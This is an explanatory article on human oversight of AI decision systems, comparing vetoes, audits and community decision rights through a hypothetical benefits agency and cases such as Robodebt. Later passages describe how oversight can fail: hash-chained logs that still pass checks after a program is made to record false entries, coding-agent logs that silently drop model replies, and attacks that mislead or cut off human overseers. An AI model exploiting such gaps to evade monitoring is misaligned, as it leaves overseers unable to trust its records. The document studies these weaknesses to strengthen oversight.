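# Human oversight of AI systems: vetoes, audits and community decision rights

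## What vetoes, audits and community decision rights are, and the errors each is meant to catch

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement that lets people notice and correct what an AI system does or how an organisation uses it. Governments and companies promise it when software helps decide who gets a loan or a welfare payment, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The term covers vetoes, audits and community decision rights. A veto lets a person block or reverse what the system produces. In an audit, someone later examines records that the organisation kept. Community decision rights let the people on whom an organisation wants to use a system decide whether it can do so at all.

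Most writing on the subject is about the first of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, and it concentrates on the time before an output takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more widely, as a deliberate activity, often spread over several levels of an organisation, in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Intervening can mean retraining or redesigning the system as well as correcting one output, so an engineer who studies a month of records also counts as an overseer. Neither definition includes a role for the people affected by the outcome, although the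 EDPS paper discusses them later.

### One decision, from adoption to audit

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a month for a payment to people on low incomes. Of these, 1,000 come from people with irregular income, such as waiters on changing shifts. The agency buys software that reads each claim and proposes to pay or reject it. The firm that built the software is the developer (the AI Act says "provider"), and the agency that uses it is the deployer.

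The choices that lead to a rejected claim begin before the claimant fills in a form, when someone decides whether to use the software, what to use it for and which rules it will apply. A **decision right** is a power to approve, refuse or set conditions on these choices, and it binds whoever wants to use the system. Suppose the affected community, meaning the people on whom the agency uses the software or who otherwise bear its effects, held this right through an elected council. The agency could not switch the software on without the council's consent, and the council could limit that consent to a year.

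**Consultation** is a duty to hear people's views that leaves the decision with someone else. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation made the distinction between being consulted and having the power to decide famous. An agency that only has to consult can buy software that everyone it consulted opposed. In England in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school exam grades from schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so students would not have gained that power by joining it.

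A claim arrives, and the software proposes to reject it. The **log** is the system's record of its inputs, outputs and actions, and of what people did with them. For this claim, it might hold the income figures the software read, the proposed rejection, the caseworker's name and the number of seconds she kept the file open, but none of this helps the claimant on the day of the decision.

A **veto** is a person's power to stop, reject or reverse a system's output or action in a particular case, or to switch the system off. If the caseworker replaces the system's proposed rejection of a claim with a decision to pay, she has used her veto to make an override. She has to do this within the intervention window, the time in which a veto can still prevent or undo the effect. The window may stay open after the rejection letter has gone out, because the claimant can appeal and the agency can pay the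 arrears, although this cannot restore a flat the claimant lost in the meantime. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a list of forms of human involvement by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. Her list has re-examination after a person contests an output alongside prior approval, live monitoring and the stop button.

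An **audit** comes months later and examines logs, cases or the system itself against a stated standard. It is independent if someone other than the system's operator carries it out. The EDPS wants auditors to examine the staff's working conditions as well as the software, including whether operators have enough time, how uncritically they rely on the outputs and whether their managers welcome a challenge. Where an agency handles too many decisions to check them all, reviewers may check a sample. The EDPS points out that harm may already have happened by then, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no check at all. The findings can still lead back to the first step, where the agency repairs the software or the council declines to renew its consent.

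### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe the caseworker as a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human had to authorise a consequential act, and in machine learning, the human supplied answers to train the model further. A second phrase, "human on the loop", usually means that a person can intervene but does not have to.

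Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that "in the loop" now covers both a worker who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose sorting the cases by the human's causal role. A human in the loop is *constitutive*, meaning the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. A human on the loop is *corrective*, meaning the process produces decisions by default, but she can prevent, modify or override them from outside. They compare the constitutive human to a gate and the corrective one to a switch.

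At the benefits agency, whether the caseworker is in the loop or on the loop depends on what happens if she does nothing. She is in the loop if no rejection takes effect until she signs it, so an unsigned claim waits. She is on the loop if the rejection letters go out on Friday unless she stops them, so doing nothing means the claimant is rejected. Her screen could look the same in either case. Baum and Laux find this distinction in an older engineering scale of automation levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Although the human's role changes in kind between these levels, the scale presents the change as one more step towards automation.

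The caseworker holds a veto in both offices, since refusing to sign blocks a rejection just as a stop button does. Baum and Laux nonetheless reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role, and only where the person is prepared for it and able to reduce risk substantially. They see someone who has to click "approve" on every claim as part of the process itself. This is partly a choice of words, and they acknowledge that legal writers often treat a human presence in the decision chain as oversight. But there is also a practical worry that a required signature shows only that someone signed, and a caseworker who signs everything gives nominal review, which has little chance of changing an outcome. One person can hold both roles, though Baum and Laux warn that she may then lose her critical distance and fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough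 checking. Where an organisation has nobody to replace her, they suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level.

Their taxonomy also divides corrective involvement by time. In the *synchronous* mode, a person can act before an individual output takes effect. A caseworker who reviews a week's rejections on Thursday, before the agency releases them on Friday, still counts as synchronous. *Asynchronous* involvement, such as a weekly reading of logs, can improve only later decisions, not the ones under review. In the *anticipatory* mode, people set limits for the system in advance and revise them in light of how it behaves. Conditions that a community attaches to its consent would fit here, provided that the community can revisit them. But the taxonomy does not specify who should set the limits, so limits set by the agency's own managers would fit just as well. It also concentrates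 on systems already in operation and largely leaves out the initial decision about whether to have the system.

A university course gives a small real example of the asynchronous mode. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed the logs of an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor marked an answer as poor, the student had already read it. The lecturer also wanted to check the quality of the comments before they changed anything, so the team used them to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made a difference. A study of eight tutors on one course can't show how common this is, but any review of logs involves the delay it describes. Baum co-wrote the study,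 so it is not an independent test of the taxonomy.

AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, often mix the positions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of the "loops" that programmers write to direct coding agents. Human approval appears in 36% of them, mostly for actions that are destructive, cost money or reach live or outside systems. The other steps run without approval. The approver is often just the user, whom the agent asks for permission as it works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that this blurs the line between using a system and overseeing it.

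Some researchers would drop the "loop" metaphor altogether. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that it suits a robot, where information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back to motors, but not a decision about a person, which has no such return path. They think the label lets organisations advertise safety without saying what the reviewer does, much as greenwashing advertises a concern for nature. Baum and Laux also distrust the metaphor, and their causal test answers part of the objection, because anyone can check it by asking what the system does when nobody acts. But Wilson and colleagues also want to know what reviewers can see and whether their interventions have any meaningful effect, which only evidence about reviewers at work can show.

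### Three kinds of error

Suppose that three things go wrong at the invented agency in the same month.

The software makes 100 scattered mistakes, each visible in the claimant's case file. For example, it counts one claimant's payslip twice and treats another's loan as wages. These are *case errors*, meaning that a careful reader of that one file can see that the output is wrong.

A systematic fault causes the software to wrongly reject another 100 claims, all from people with irregular income. The software forecasts each claimant's earnings for the coming month, and its forecasts for these people are too high. Each file shows a forecast a little above the income limit and a history of uneven earnings, so each rejection looks plausible on its own. This is a *pattern error*, a fault that shows only when someone compares many rejections.

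The agency also has a harsh rule that stops a person's payment after a missed appointment. The software applies the rule exactly as the agency intended, and 300 people lose their payment. Here the fault, if it is one, lies in the *purpose*, which is what the agency wanted the software to do.

| Kind of error | At the invented agency | Mechanism that expects to catch it | When | Who must notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
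| Case error | 100 scattered mistakes, visible in the file | Veto | Before the decision takes effect, or on appeal | The caseworker, or the claimant who appeals |
| Pattern error | 100 irregular-income claims wrongly rejected, each plausible alone | Log and audit | Once enough decisions have accumulated | Someone who compares many claims |
| Wrong purpose | 300 people without payment under a rule that works as intended | Decision right | Before adoption, or when consent comes up for renewal | The people who live under the rule |

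Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line between the first two kinds. Their "real-time" layer of oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Their "systemic" layer uses data from days or weeks, because unequal treatment of a group may appear only across many decisions. For example, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, a pattern no officer could have seen from a single case file. The officers may have had good reason to trust the tool, so the figure does not prove that they stopped thinking.

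An auditor at the benefits agency would need access to a log that records which claimants had irregular income. Otherwise the auditor couldn't tell the 100 wrong rejections from the other rejections. The auditor would also need something to compare the forecasts with, such as the claimants' later earnings.

Neither the caseworker nor the auditor is well placed to deal with the missed-appointments rule. The caseworker sees a missed appointment and a correctly applied rule. She could refuse to apply it, but she would then be substituting her judgment for the agency's policy, one claimant at a time. An auditor who checks against the agency's rulebook will report full compliance. An audit against the law could catch the rule if it were unlawful, but many harsh rules are lawful. The agency's director would probably deny that the rule is an error, and some residents might agree. A community decision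 right gives residents, rather than the agency, the power to settle that disagreement. The EDPS comes close to this position. It argues that human oversight alone cannot fully repair a system that conflicts with fundamental rights, and it recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment as one of the additional safeguards.

The table shows who is expected to catch each error, but people sometimes catch errors assigned to someone else. A caseworker who has rejected several waiters in a week may grow suspicious and tell the engineers. Claimants may compare their letters and notice the pattern before an auditor does. Langer and colleagues report that the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami, speaking at the Dagstuhl seminar, described users who had investigated and documented algorithmic harms that formal audits often miss, particularly harms to marginalised groups. Such discoveries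 depend on someone's initiative, and whoever makes one still needs a person with the power to act on it.

Programmes can also go wrong in more than one way at once. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but by the EDPS's account many sent them on without a proper review, under internal targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. A more careful employee could have spared some recipients a false debt, but vetoing individual notices could not have removed the targets, which management had set.

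## The case for a human veto

A careful employee in the Robodebt scheme could have held back a false debt notice before it reached the recipient, which no later audit could have done. For the same reason, the EDPS regards oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind. Johann Laux, co-author of the gate-and-switch taxonomy, went further on the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 podcast *The Human Interface*, describing people as sometimes the "last line of defense" in managing a system's risks.

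Defenders of the veto also argue that a human reviewer may have information that the system never received, and that the claimant can hold her to account. Some philosophers argue that a machine alone should not judge a person when the stakes are high.

### Facts the system never received

Suppose a cleaner phones the benefits agency to say that her employer closed last week. The form has no field for phone calls, so the software uses her old payslips and recommends rejecting her claim. A caseworker who has read the note of the call can approve the claim. The EDPS gives similar examples, such as income records that conflict with what a claimant declared, or hardship that no document shows. It wants systems to pass such claims to a person, but warns that a system may not recognise an unusual case and may process it as usual. If a caseworker must sign every rejection, a person sees the cleaner's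 claim even if the software doesn't flag it.

Most people who want a human appeal probably have this kind of mistake in mind and want to say "You got my facts wrong", according to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*. The essay criticises this version of the right, arguing that adding human review to an algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Experiments can test that claim about reviewers' performance, but even if it is true on average, the software still can't use information that nobody entered, such as a phone call.

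Designers may also leave out something that matters to the decision. The philosopher John Tasioulas gives the example of bail in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote about unwanted variation in human judgment, treat a bail decision mainly as a forecast of whether the accused will flee or reoffend. Tasioulas objects that the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependents also matter. There may be no single best way to balance these, so two judges can reasonably reach different decisions. He sees this as a reason to leave such choices to people. He grants that this makes decisions less consistent, because defendants in similar positions may get different results, and he doesn't claim that either consideration always outweighs the other.

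### Someone to answer for the decision

On the same podcast, Ali Shah, who advises companies on AI at the consultancy Accenture, said that somebody should be accountable for what is done to people, for example when they apply for a bank loan. Tasioulas develops the point by comparing cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient may not care whether a doctor or a program finds the tumour, as long as the finding is accurate. But a defendant sentenced by a "robot judge" loses something even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's. Tasioulas thinks the rule of law includes an ideal of reciprocity among fellow citizens, which a machine can't take part in. It can't answer for its decision as a judge can, and explaining how it works may not give the defendant reasons he can understand. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas says these questions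 would remain even if AI made better decisions.

An answerable person can easily become a scapegoat. Laux borrows Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe this. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the person working with a machine takes blame that would otherwise fall on the technology. Laux recalls that after two Boeing crashes, people first blamed the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the nose down. The argument from answerability therefore supports a veto only where the person who holds it could have changed the outcome. A caseworker whose manager forbids overrides could not have changed it, even if the agency puts the caseworker's name on the letter.

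Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes the argument from dignity. Even if an AI system reached the same conclusions as human experts, she argues, someone facing life in prison or an insurer's refusal to cover life-saving treatment would still deserve a human decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake in that person's life, and who makes and communicates the decision. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight" and treats it as part of the respect that people owe one another as people. She thinks handing over such judgments is also a loss for the decision-makers, who stop exercising their own moral capacities. She limits the claim to some high-stakes decisions, mainly within relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judge and defendant or doctor and patient. She wants public deliberation to settle which decisions qualify.

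Susienka's argument requires a person to consider the claimant's case and decide it, and many vetoes don't provide this. A supervisor who watches a dashboard and could stop a rejection has not decided the case, and may never have read the claimant's name. A veto comes closer to meeting the requirement when the person who holds it looks at only a few files an hour.

Others think the quality of the decision should come first. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) discusses an article by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. He would replace it with a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi reply to a common version of this view, that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an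 improvement. They argue that it overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. The two sides disagree about whether the way a decision is made matters apart from its result. A claimant who needs the rent by Friday may care far more about the result, while a defendant facing prison may also care about how the decision is made.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers accuracy and dignity as reasons for the European version of the right and concludes that the right has failed on all counts. He still wants the law to protect human agency, but by means that go beyond putting a person in the loop. Governments have been more favourable. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed some form of the right.

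### The forms a veto takes

The benefits agency could give people a veto at four points.

| Form | What triggers it | Errors it can still prevent | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect | Every output, or every output of a chosen kind | Any mistake the approver sees, including one whose effects nobody could undo | Mistakes in outputs that need no approval |
| Override of a recommendation | The reviewer disagrees with the system | A wrong recommendation, if she has a better answer in time | Cases the system never brought to her attention |
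| Stop control | Signs that the whole system has gone wrong | Further outputs from the faulty system | Everything that has already taken effect |
| Review on request | The affected person complains | Continuing or reversible harm | Harm already suffered, and errors nobody complains about |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes control in the loop, where a decision waits for a person's approval, as the strongest kind of control and the slowest. It warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and recommends reserving it for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. For an AI agent that plans and acts over a long task, the paper describes approval of each action as impossible "by construction", so designers have to choose which actions need approval.

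A person who approves an AI system's decisions may only be able to refuse them, and a refusal can leave a claimant waiting. A caseworker with the power to override can settle the claim, but only if the system has produced a decision to override. If a hospital's warning system raises no alarm about a patient who is getting worse, for example, the doctor has to notice the decline without its help.

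A stop control suits a different emergency, such as the benefits software rejecting every claim one morning. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists shutdown as one possible intervention, alongside manual takeover, corrections to the model's parameters and a call to the developers. Stopping the software also stops its correct decisions, so the agency needs staff who can still decide claims by hand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that whoever watches the system also needs a way to tell a bad action from one that is merely unusual.

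Review on request begins with the claimant, who often knows her own circumstances better than anyone at the agency. The EDPS says that deployers must explain a decision well enough for her to understand and challenge it. Some claimants will be too ill or frightened to challenge a decision, and few will challenge one that overpays them.

A white paper from the Oxford University Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) proposes a qualified right to a human decision. The proposal would ban certain automated decisions and let people opt out of or appeal others. The appeal is a form of review on request. An opt-out takes effect earlier than any of the four vetoes, because the claimant can choose a human before the software produces anything to reject.

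### What a working veto needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs *causal power*, the means to change what happens, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and judge what her intervention would do. She also needs *self-control*, which exhaustion or a threat can take away, and *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to do the job properly. Most of these conditions depend on her employer as much as on her.

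The person holding the veto needs information that is independent of the system's output. Baum and Laux test this by asking whether she could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by other means. A radiologist who reads a mammogram herself passes, even if software has marked some areas on the image, but a surgeon who sees the edge of a tumour only through an AI-generated overlay does not. Independence can also weaken over time. In another of their examples, an intensive care doctor has used a warning system for so long that she has adopted its framing of risk, and she may keep that framing even when she overrides an alert. The caseworker at the benefits agency needs the payslips themselves, because a summary written by the software may repeat the software's mistake.

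Competence means knowing both the subject and the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) doubts that anyone without training in radiology or finance can effectively oversee systems in those fields. It also wants training to include examples of the system getting things wrong. People who feel less expert than the machine tend to defer to it. Overseers also need instructions on when they may intervene, but many organisations never write them.

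The time a reviewer needs depends on what she is judging. She can confirm in a moment that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows a traffic offence. If ten caseworkers shared the benefits agency's 10,000 monthly claims, each would have 50 a day, or nine minutes per claim in a working day of seven and a half hours. If the agency kept only two caseworkers because the software "does most of the work", they would have less than two minutes per claim, even without breaks or phone calls.

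A reviewer with the formal power to override may still be afraid to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says she can act freely only if she doesn't fear open or implied consequences from her employer. In Poland, advisers at public job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The software's reputation can also make a reviewer afraid to override it, because she has to explain herself if the recommendation turns out to be right but can blame the software if she accepts a wrong one.

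Finally, the intervention window has to stay open long enough for the overseer to notice the error, understand it and act. A car that brakes automatically in an emergency doesn't leave time for this. Baum and Laux note that a person may still be able to adjust the braking thresholds in advance, but can't correct the braking as it happens. At the benefits agency, the window may last for weeks because a claimant can appeal.

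A log can show that a human overrode an AI system without showing whether the override came in time to take effect. Suppose the software proposes to stop a claimant's payment, and the caseworker changes the decision to "pay" at 14:05, but the bank's file for that day closed at 14:00. The log shows a successful override, and the claimant gets nothing until the next payment run. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, raised this problem on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, with the example of a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to show that she did so, but not what she saw on the screen or whether she could still intervene. Royce Priem replied that these two facts exist only at the moment of the decision, so a system has to capture them then or lose them. In the payment example, the log would need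 to record whether the bank file was still open. The thread offers no data for its claim that few organisations keep such records, but the argument for keeping them doesn't depend on that claim.

### Design proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several proposals are meant to protect the reviewer's own judgment. The EDPS suggests that, where there is time, she could record her decision before the system shows her its output. For critical decisions, it suggests a second reviewer, who either checks the first reviewer's decision or judges the case without seeing that decision. The second option gives two independent opinions but requires two full reviews of the same file. Baum and Laux propose that software point out where the reviewer disagrees with an independent benchmark, so that she has a reason to look again.

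People find it harder to stay attentive when errors are rare. The EDPS describes a method from X-ray screening, in which software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable times and immediately tells the screener whether she found them. A benefits agency could do something similar with invented claims that contain a known mistake. That would also show the agency which mistakes its caseworkers miss, provided it used the results to help them rather than punish them.

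Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops to find out what reviewers need. Four groups of three people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. They asked for a clear role, some insight into how the AI had reached its marks, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other reviewers. They then designed interfaces on paper. The researchers combined the results with theories of good work into twelve design considerations, but paper designs can't show whether reviewers would catch more errors.

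Faas and colleagues later put some of these ideas into the software that the eight statistics tutors used. A filter let the tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the task more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community, which they valued. But they still doubted whether their comments mattered, and the researchers conclude that no interface can make overseers feel they have an impact if they never learn what their interventions changed. A caseworker with a veto has an advantage over the tutors if the agency lets her see that the claimant got paid, because she then knows what her veto changed.

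Ditz and colleagues treat human oversight as something that itself needs protection. An attacker may find it easier to mislead, threaten or bribe the person overseeing a system than to tamper with the system, and could also try to cut that person off from the controls. They recommend that organisations map these weak points in advance and apply ordinary security measures such as encryption, staff training and practice attacks. They offer a method for finding threats but don't measure how often such attacks happen.

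### Errors that one reader can see

Most of these proposals help one person judge one case better. They depend on that person being able to see the error in that case. The EDPS warns against expecting defects to be obvious, because flawed algorithms often produce subtle problems that even well-trained users miss.

Even with an hour for each claim, the original payslips, a manager who welcomed overrides and a colleague to check her work, the caseworker might not catch the 100 wrongful rejections of claims from people with irregular income. Each rejection would still look plausible on its own, so she and her colleague could reasonably let it stand. The veto is better suited to errors she can recognise when she opens a single file, such as the loan that the software counted as wages.

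## The case for logs and audits

An auditor can compare the benefits agency's 1,000 irregular-income claims and find the forecasting fault that a caseworker can't see in any single file. Supporters of logs and audits also say that someone with no stake in a decision can review the record of it, and that people may act more carefully if they expect a review.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives an invented example of a fault that can be seen only across many cases. Doctors in a hospital group use a language model to draft their notes. Months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of patients whose follow-up came late after an abnormal test result. Any one delay could be a busy doctor's mistake. To find out whether the software contributed, the office needs to know which version was running at each visit,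 what instructions it had and how often doctors accepted its drafts almost unchanged. In many organisations, these details are scattered across configuration files, vendor documents and emails.

The cause may also lie outside the software. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) starts from English administrative law, under which a court usually asks whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. A judge doesn't need to understand how a model works inside to ask whether officials ignored a relevant fact. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records from every stage, beginning with the decision to commission a system. At the benefits agency, the purchase file might show that the developer tested the forecasts only on people with steady salaries, which the caseworker would never see in a claimant's file.

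### An examiner with no stake in the decision

A manager who chose the software has a reason not to find fault with it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a 2026 paper on AI in US government, warns that an agency's own auditors may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. It suggests adding outside auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Internal audits can still help an organisation improve its systems, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders don't see them as credible or independent.

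Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for independent audits of companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, but outsiders have good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". An independent auditor can examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do. To protect that independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a market for audits.

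Much of what researchers call AI auditing lacks this independence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and over 66% were only concepts or proposals.

A record can also protect the person under examination. *AUDITA* (2026) traces this idea to PeerReview, a design for computer networks in which every machine signs its messages and other machines check the logs. The signatures link a fault to the machine responsible and let a machine that behaved correctly disprove a false accusation. Similarly, if the agency blamed the caseworker for a wrongful rejection, she could use a log to point to the 200 other files it had given her that day.

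### When people expect an audit

Some of the best evidence that expecting an audit changes conduct comes from public spending. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, measuring missing spending as the gap between the villages' official accounts and engineers' estimates of what each road should have cost. In some villages, the government announced that an audit was certain, rather than the usual 4% chance, which reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Getting more villagers to take part in monitoring had little overall effect, because it reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three quarters of the cost.

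Brazil's federal government chooses which municipalities to audit by public lottery. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016) found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. J-PAL's summary of this research, *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, reports that audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as misfiled documents. The irregular-income forecasts resemble mismanagement more than theft, since nobody at the agency meant them to be wrong. The prospect of an audit might stop a manager from telling staff to sign everything, but it can't make an engineer fix a fault she doesn't know about.

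Experiments on whether accountability improves the performance of people who work with automated aids have mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their performance didn't significantly change it. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, except when the researchers held them accountable. One small experiment on students is weak evidence of how an experienced caseworker would behave.

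### What a log entry needs to contain

Suppose the benefits agency rejects anyone whose forecast earnings for the coming month exceed €1,200. A useful log entry for one rejected claim might look like this.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Opened 10:14:20, closed 10:15:05 | How long the review took, and whether it came before the rejection took effect |
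| System version | Forecast model 3.2, limit €1,200 | Whether the errors began with an update or a new limit |
| Input | Four payslips, irregular income | Whether the software misread the file, and which group the claimant belongs to |
| Output | Forecast €1,260, reject | What the software recommended, and how far its forecast was from later earnings |
| Reviewer | Caseworker 12 | Who made the decision, and whether she had the training and authority to make it |
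| Action | Accepted the rejection | How often staff override the software |
| Reason | "Forecast above limit" | Whether she had grounds of her own or only repeated the software's |

The system version should cover both the model and its settings. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) includes the threshold in each record because a reviewer has to reconstruct the policy as well as the score. A forecast of €1,260 leads to a rejection if the limit is €1,200, but not if it is €1,300. Some systems use random numbers, so they can give different outputs for the same input. For these, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests considering whether to log the "seed" that determines the random numbers, so that an auditor can repeat the result.

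*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that many logs hold enough information to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the system had the right data or was fit for the purpose. *Brain API* (2026) compared its own detailed record with an ordinary log of accepted and rejected requests, using six questions that an auditor might ask. An auditor could answer all six from the detailed record but only two from the ordinary log. The ordinary log didn't show, for example, what else the system had considered, and a benefits log that contained only "rejected" would have the same weakness. The developers chose the questions themselves, so the score is weak evidence about other logs.

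Auditors also have to be careful about what they conclude from a missing record. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagine a firm that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the approval log for that hour has disappeared. The auditor can't report that nobody approved the email, because someone may have. Zhao and colleagues would have her call the case undecidable and name the missing record. Similarly, a blank reviewer field at the benefits agency could mean that nobody looked at the claim or that the software failed to save a name.

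Cobbe and colleagues argue that records should show what people actually did, because daily practice often differs from the manual. But they don't want organisations to record everything. Important entries can be hard to find in a huge log, and a detailed history of benefit claims could harm claimants if it leaked or the police took an interest in it.

### How chained hashes expose later changes

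A log is less useful if someone can rewrite it unnoticed before the auditor arrives. One common protection uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but changing even one digit gives a completely different code. Ojewale and colleagues built a small logging program that uses SHA-256, a widely used hash function. If the entry in the table were the second in the benefits agency's log, the method would work as follows.

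1. The software writes entry 1, adds a fixed starting word and calculates the hash of the two together. Call this code H₁.
2. It writes entry 2, adds H₁ and calculates H₂. It treats every later entry the same way, so that Hₙ = hash(entry n + Hₙ₋₁). Each code therefore depends on all the entries before it.
3. In June, a manager changes the closing time in entry 2 from 10:15:05 to 10:25:05, so that a 45-second review seems to have taken more than ten minutes.
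4. An auditor recalculates the codes from the start. Entry 1 still gives H₁, but the altered entry 2 no longer gives the stored H₂, so she knows where the chain breaks.

The manager could replace H₂ too, but then entry 3 would fail the check. But if he can write to the whole log, he can recalculate every code from entry 2 onwards, and the forged chain will pass. He can also delete the last few entries, because what remains is still a valid chain. To prevent this, the agency could send the latest code to an outside body every evening, so that the auditor can compare the log with a code the manager can't change.

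Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a log that arranges its hashes in a tree. This makes large logs faster to audit, because an auditor can check one entry without recalculating a whole chain of hashes. Auditors challenge the log's keeper to prove that particular entries are still there and that the log agrees with what the auditors saw earlier. But as Crosby and Wallach acknowledge, the design protects only what the keeper logged before turning dishonest.

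None of this can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agency's system rejected claims in bulk overnight and put a caseworker's name on each one, the hashes would still match. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with aider, a program that directs an AI model to write code. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made the program record false entries. In 14 runs the log left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it included a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

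Logs can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified release of another coding program, SWE-agent. When the model sent several commands at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs in one set, and nothing in the saved record showed a gap.

Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they had kept a second record outside the program. In another test, comparing the two records exposed 64 of the 66 alterations they had made and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Zhao and colleagues give a simple proof that one log isn't enough. If the operator writes the only log, a month without violations and a month in which the operator left one out can leave identical records, so no check on those records can tell the months apart. The benefits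 agency could compare its log with the office login system, which would show whether the caseworker was signed in that night, but not whether she had read the payslips.

### Auditing records, outcomes and controls

An audit of *records* checks whether the log is complete and follows the rules. The auditor might check that every rejection has a named reviewer, then compare the logged times with those in the login system. The agency could pass this audit even if its software wrongly rejected the same 100 people.

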